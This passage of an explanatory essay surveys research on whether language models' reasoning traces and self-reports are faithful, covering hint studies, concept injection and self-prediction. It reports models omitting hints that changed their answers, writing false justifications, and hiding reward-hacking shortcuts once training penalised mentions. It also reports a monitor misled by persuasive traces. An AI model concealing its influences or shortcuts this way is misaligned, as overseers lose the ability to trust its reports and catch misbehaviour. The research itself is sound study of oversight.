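Twelve models each answered 498 questions with this hint, for a total of 5,976 runs. In 2,034 of them, or 34%, the model switched to the professor's wrong answer. The trace included an acknowledgement of the hint in 53.9% of those cases, or about 1,096. Anyone relying on the traces to identify when the hint had changed the answer would have missed the other 938 or so, nearly half.

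Across the five hints that Young expressed in words, the traces acknowledged 7,161 of 10,276 influences, or 69.7%. By model, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates. By hint, it ranged from 35.5%, when the answer was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, to 79.4%, when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

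These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. A different way of judging the same traces raised his overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The results show that traces often leave out something that changed the answer, but they do not establish a single rate at which this happens.

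Traces were still much more informative than final answers. Young searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor", and found them in an average of about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. This measure is rough, since a trace can mention a professor without relying on one, but it suggests that models often write down an influence and then leave it out of their answers.

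A model's written reasoning can carry its conclusion even if it doesn't mention the hint that prompted the reasoning. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for D, write them down and then choose D because of them. Likewise, a shopper's silent remark about the stockings, "These are the best", could have led to the choice even though it left out what prompted the remark.

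According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the steps of a model's reasoning trace without being named in it. For some models, more than half the traces that didn't mention the hint were classed as faithful by other measures. Planted hints are therefore a good test of whether a trace reports everything that influenced the model, but a poor test of whether the trace is the vehicle of its conclusion.

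### When training penalises the words

The Anthropic researchers also trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. According to Young, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of their traces. Exame adds that they often wrote false justifications instead. In this case, rewarding certain answers was enough to make the models' written reasoning differ from how they chose their answers.

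*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

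Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released Google model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training, so someone who judged only by the traces would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the traces were no longer visible to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

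The earlier sentences about shortcuts may have helped produce them rather than only reporting them, even though the model could later take shortcuts without writing such sentences. During training, it may have learned to do without sentences it had previously relied on. It may also have learned to express the same plan in more innocent words, which would guide its actions in the same way.

If we read a trace as a report, the result means that a mention of a shortcut is much stronger evidence than no mention. Even at the end of the Google run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, and a trace that describes one is a good reason to look for it. A trace that mentions none is only mildly reassuring, and less so if training penalised such mentions. So a reader needs to know how developers trained the model as well as what it wrote.

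For this reason, Google avoids using the monitors that read its models' traces as a training signal, but accidental exposure of traces during training is not rare. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward system while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought", another name for a trace.) OpenAI also found that some of its automatic graders had received traces during training. Its analysis presents evidence that this did not make the traces less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. So exposure doesn't always do the kind of damage that Google saw, and the effect probably depends on what the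 training rewards and how strongly.

The contents of a trace can also mislead a reader. Exame describes a simulated security test in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI did not explain why the extra text made the checker worse. The trace may have contained a persuasive justification for each action, which the checker accepted, much as a listener might accept the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel. In other studies, however, reading traces helped monitors find problems they would otherwise have missed.

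## Checking a system's reports about its own internal states

Sometimes a trace doesn't contain the conclusion. Suppose a model is planning the woman's evening. Its trace covers only the length of the walk and what else she needs, and it then advises her to buy the milk tomorrow. Asked whether it had concluded that the shop would be shut, it answers that it had. This may well be true, but the trace doesn't confirm it. Anyone could have guessed that answer from the advice, and the model may only be guessing too.

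Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions that would make such an answer more than a guess.

- *Accuracy.* The model's description of its state is true.
- *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so it would have been different if the state had been different. A model may correctly describe itself as a language model only because training taught it those words.
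- *Internality.* The state affects the description through the model's internal workings, not through text it has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers the fact about its state before or while reporting it, so that the report is not where this knowledge first appears.

A report that meets the second condition is a *grounded report*, but grounding isn't enough here. If the model had thought that the shop shut at ten, it would have advised her to go at once. If it then worked out its answer by rereading that advice, it would have said that it had *not* concluded the shop would be shut. Its report would have changed with its state, but the internality condition excludes it because the change came only through advice that anyone can read.

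To illustrate the last condition, Lindsey imagines a researcher who stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The report would be accurate, but the model would not have recognised anything about its state until it finished the sentence.

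### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers usually can't check a model's reports about its internal states because they don't know what state it was in. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, addressed this by using a method called *concept injection* to put Claude models into a known state.

1. Lindsey asked a model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and recorded its *activations*, the numbers inside the network, just before it answered.
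2. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that roughly represents dust.
3. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one.
4. During some of these conversations, Lindsey added the dust pattern to the model's activations.
5. A second model judged the answer. To succeed, the first model had to say coherently that it noticed something, do so before mentioning dust, and identify the concept correctly.

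Across 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best strength and place in the network. The successes were not lucky guesses, because none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials with nothing injected. In one of the odder failures, the model denied noticing anything after Lindsey injected "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

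Asking whether the model notices anything tests the fourth condition indirectly. Injecting a pattern for dust might make a model say "dust", but it has no obvious tendency to make it say "yes". It could do so by making the model agree with everything, so Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in wrong "yes" answers. But according to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injection makes smaller models more likely to agree even that people can breathe underwater without equipment, so their claims to have noticed a thought are not evidence of introspection.

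Lindsey suggests that the model may only detect that its activations are abnormal. It would then name dust because the pattern makes it more likely to talk about dust, not because it has examined the pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues similarly that models can detect that something has happened to them without having access to what it was. This would be real but very limited self-knowledge, like the awareness Peters described, in which someone is aware of being in *that* state without classifying it.

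Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on how one knows what one meant. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to its activations before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant it and made up a reason, much as people did for photographs they had not chosen. Adding the pattern afterwards had no such effect. The model's answer evidently depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text of the conversation, but it was wrong about what the model had done.

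### Where the report comes from

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used a task that doesn't need a second model to judge the answers. They showed a model ten labelled words and either added a concept pattern at one of them or added nothing. The model had to name the right position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first thing it produced, so that it could not work out the answer from its own text. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Three small models that anyone can download did better, with Llama 3.1 8B averaging 44%, Qwen3 4B 54% and Gemma 3 12B 66%.

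The researchers then traced the answers to particular *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When they reset 32 heads to their undisturbed values, each model became more likely to answer "none". When they redirected one or two other heads to a different word, the models tended to name that word's position instead. This is unusually direct evidence that a report can be grounded in an internal state, because the researchers changed the steps between the two and the report changed.

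However, these figures overstate how well the models do, because Zou and colleagues chose the strength and layer that worked best for each model and kept only the 300 concepts it had located most accurately in a preliminary round. Llama also gave many false alarms, reporting a change in 87% of the runs where nothing had changed in one version of the task.

Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026) reported a very different result. He gave models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters ordinary test questions on subjects such as arithmetic and general knowledge. During some of the questions, he switched off, rescaled, replaced or added noise to part of the model's internal activity, then asked the model whether anything had changed. He compared these runs with sham runs, in which he altered nothing, and with random disturbances. He also gave an unaltered copy of the model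 the same visible text to find out how much an outside reader could infer from it.

Ferrara made more than 78,000 measurements. Using a model's answers to pick the altered run from a pair of one altered and one sham run would have worked 50.07% of the time in the main set of 11,216 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the activations contained information the models could have reported, since a simple statistical *probe* trained to read them distinguished altered runs from sham runs 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another. A model that Ferrara had trained specifically to report such changes correctly classified all 100 new altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

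One untrained model, Qwen2.5 7B, always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but was less confident in that answer when something had. Its confidence alone would have picked out the altered run about 65% of the time. The youngest children in the memory study pointed to a doubtful face when they were unsure, and this model's confidence may likewise carry information that its answer does not. The drop in confidence could also be an ordinary effect of disturbing the network, which need not involve the model recognising anything.

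The two sets of results are compatible. Zou and colleagues showed what some small models can do with carefully selected patterns and a short list of answers, while Ferrara did not select his interventions for how well models could report them. Ferrara's test is therefore closer to the usual situation for anyone relying on a model's reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the same gap for what it calls pain states. These states changed a model's behaviour, and the researchers could still read them from the activations where the answer was forming. Apart from one small increase of 2.2 percentage points, the model reported them no more often than in matched controls, though the researchers could train it to name them perfectly.

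These experiments leave out the newest large models. Opus 4.1 was among the strongest models when Lindsey tested it and did better than most of the older Claude models, so current ones may do better still. The researchers also planted concepts rather than judgements. A model that detects the concept "dust" has not reported concluding anything about dust. Lindsey mentions testing whole propositions in later experiments.

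### Knowing what one would say

In another kind of test, researchers ask the model to predict its own behaviour and don't alter its activations. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, give the example of a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". They asked it, without letting it write out any reasoning, what the second letter of its response *would* be. The right answer for this model is "u", but it would be "v" for a model that would have written "Everest".

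In one experiment, researchers trained a model on thousands of facts about its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and compared how well each predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

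Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from another company's model, without teaching it anything about how it would now behave. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests it was not just repeating facts it had learned about itself.

Here the models passed Nisbett and Wilson's test of beating an outsider's guess, but it is less clear what self-knowledge this shows. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally computes what it would write and then reads off the second letter. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that this gives the model access that an outsider lacks, but doesn't require it to represent any of its own states. Likewise, if the shop manager asks herself now whether Colin took the money, she may not learn what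 she had concluded on the bus.

The advantage also disappeared where it would have been most useful. The models could not predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Asked whether Llama would change its answer if a user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Stated grammar and the model's own probabilities

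Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without training them to describe themselves. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways. They calculated the difference in log probability between the two sentences, log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, using eight wordings.

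If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. But its answers will also match a similar model's probabilities fairly well, so Song and colleagues compared each model with others of varying similarity, including some that differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

The analysis covered the 294 pairs, out of 1,048, on which the models disagreed often enough for a difference to show. A model's answers agreed only weakly with its own probabilities (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The answers predicted those probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The result was the same when the models only had to choose which of two words better continued a passage.

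The models were usually right about the grammar when asked. They seem to have answered from their knowledge of English and not from any access to their own tendencies, as a person might recite a rule of grammar that she breaks when she talks. One objection is that probability is a poor measure of a model's grammatical knowledge, because a sentence can also be improbable because of its meaning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on both grammar and meaning. Comparing nearly identical sentences removes much of this problem, and the word prediction test avoids it because its questions are about the probabilities themselves.

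Song and colleagues suspect that Binder and colleagues found an advantage partly because they had trained the models for the task and had not accounted for how similar the models were. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Whether reading one's own output counts

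Comșa and Shanahan set a lower standard. On their minimal definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the description. Their example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among probable next words. A model has no direct access to this setting. Gemini, running at a low temperature, described its recent answers as consistent and unadventurous, and correctly inferred that its temperature was low. This counts as introspection on their definition because the temperature affected the answers, which in turn affected the report.

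Lindsey would not count this as introspection, because the link between the model's state and its report runs through the model's output. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example in which someone takes a sleeper's temperature, shows her the thermometer when she wakes, and asks whether she has a fever. Her answer is accurate and depends on her state, but she has only read a thermometer. They propose that a system introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

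They also repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, at 21 settings. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. They judged their own temperature no better than other models given the same sentence, and no better than chance. So the minimal definition allows for introspection by inference, but these models were not reliable enough to be a good example of it.

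The disagreement repeats the one about whether people know their thoughts by interpreting themselves. Comșa and Shanahan connect their definition with theories, such as Carruthers's present one, on which people understand themselves much as they understand others. But the objection is more damaging for models than for people. When the shop manager interprets her silent sentence, she uses evidence that nobody else on the bus has. A model that interprets its visible text has no such advantage, because the person questioning it can read the same text. The model's inference might still be knowledge if it is reliable, but the questioner would gain little by asking for it.

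Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" also shows that private evidence and interpretation can go together. The model's answer depended on activations that no reader of the conversation could see, and it seems to have treated them as evidence that it had intended the word. If that is right, its access was both private and interpretive, as Carruthers thinks people's access is. The model could also be wrong, as people can. A model's report can therefore meet the demand for privileged access without being the direct knowledge that Carruthers once thought conscious thoughts required.

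The definition that Song and colleagues propose has a surprising consequence when outsiders can inspect the network, because an outsider already has better access to some internal states of some models than the models themselves do. Ferrara's probe, for example, was far more accurate about the models' activations than the models' own reports were. Nobody can yet inspect the woman with the watch in this way.

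### Logging thoughts from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers use this access to build a *thought logger*, a system that works from the facts about a model's internal workings to list its attitudes as they change: what it judges, wants, intends or supposes, and how confidently. For the model planning the woman's evening, an entry might record that it judged, with 90% confidence, that the shop would be shut. Someone could compare that entry with what the model said it had concluded. Chalmers expects to find judgements in a model's activations and standing beliefs in its *weights*, the settings that training produces.

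A log of active concepts would not be enough to check a model's reports about what it is thinking. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the log would also have to show whether they belong to "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and whether the model was judging or only supposing, which the manager on the bus could not tell about herself.

Existing methods provide parts of such a log. Researchers have used probes to read the positions of the pieces from the activations of a network trained to play Othello. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the network's moves changed to suit it. But each probe detects one proposition chosen in advance, and training it requires examples in which researchers already know whether that proposition is true. Another method has found millions of features in a Claude model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, without anyone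 specifying them beforehand. Most of these features represent concepts, and researchers have only begun to work out how a model combines concepts into a claim, such as that Greg lives in Italy. None of these methods reliably distinguishes judging a claim to be true from supposing it.

Chalmers thinks a full logger would also need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Most current theories appeal to the information the state carries, how the system uses it, or both. On such a theory, a state might mean that the shop is shut because it usually occurs when shops are shut and leads the model to advise against going. This resembles Carruthers's test for a vehicle, which also identifies a thought by its causes and effects. Content may also depend on the system's surroundings. The network's internals may not determine *which* shop the state is about, just as the words "Jane's cup"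 did not determine which cup. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment or, where those are unavailable, using a description such as "the shop she usually goes to".

He expects the work to take decades, but a partial log could be useful much sooner. If researchers could reliably read just one judgement, such as whether the shop is shut, they could alter it and see whether the model's report changed too. They would have to check the log in the same way, because a logger that guessed the model's conclusions from its advice would often be right but would be no better evidence than the model's own guess.

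### Accurate reports and consciousness

Checking these reports doesn't require the model to be conscious. Chalmers applies his idea of an attitude even to a thermostat, which represents the temperature and has a goal for it. Researchers can therefore log a system's attitudes without first deciding whether it has a mind. He thinks logging conscious states would be much harder, because it would need a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to consciousness. Comșa and Shanahan presume that Gemini experienced nothing when it inferred its sampling temperature, and Ferrara describes what he measures as a flow of information.

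Whether the experiments bear on consciousness depends on the theory. Lindsey notes that on some theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it, so evidence for his fourth condition would matter. On others, such as those that require a biological brain, that evidence would be irrelevant. If a model names its "pain" without error after training, this shows that it can detect a pattern in its activations, but not that the pattern is painful. Nor does a model's failure to mention the pattern show that it feels nothing, because a model may have a state it doesn't report.
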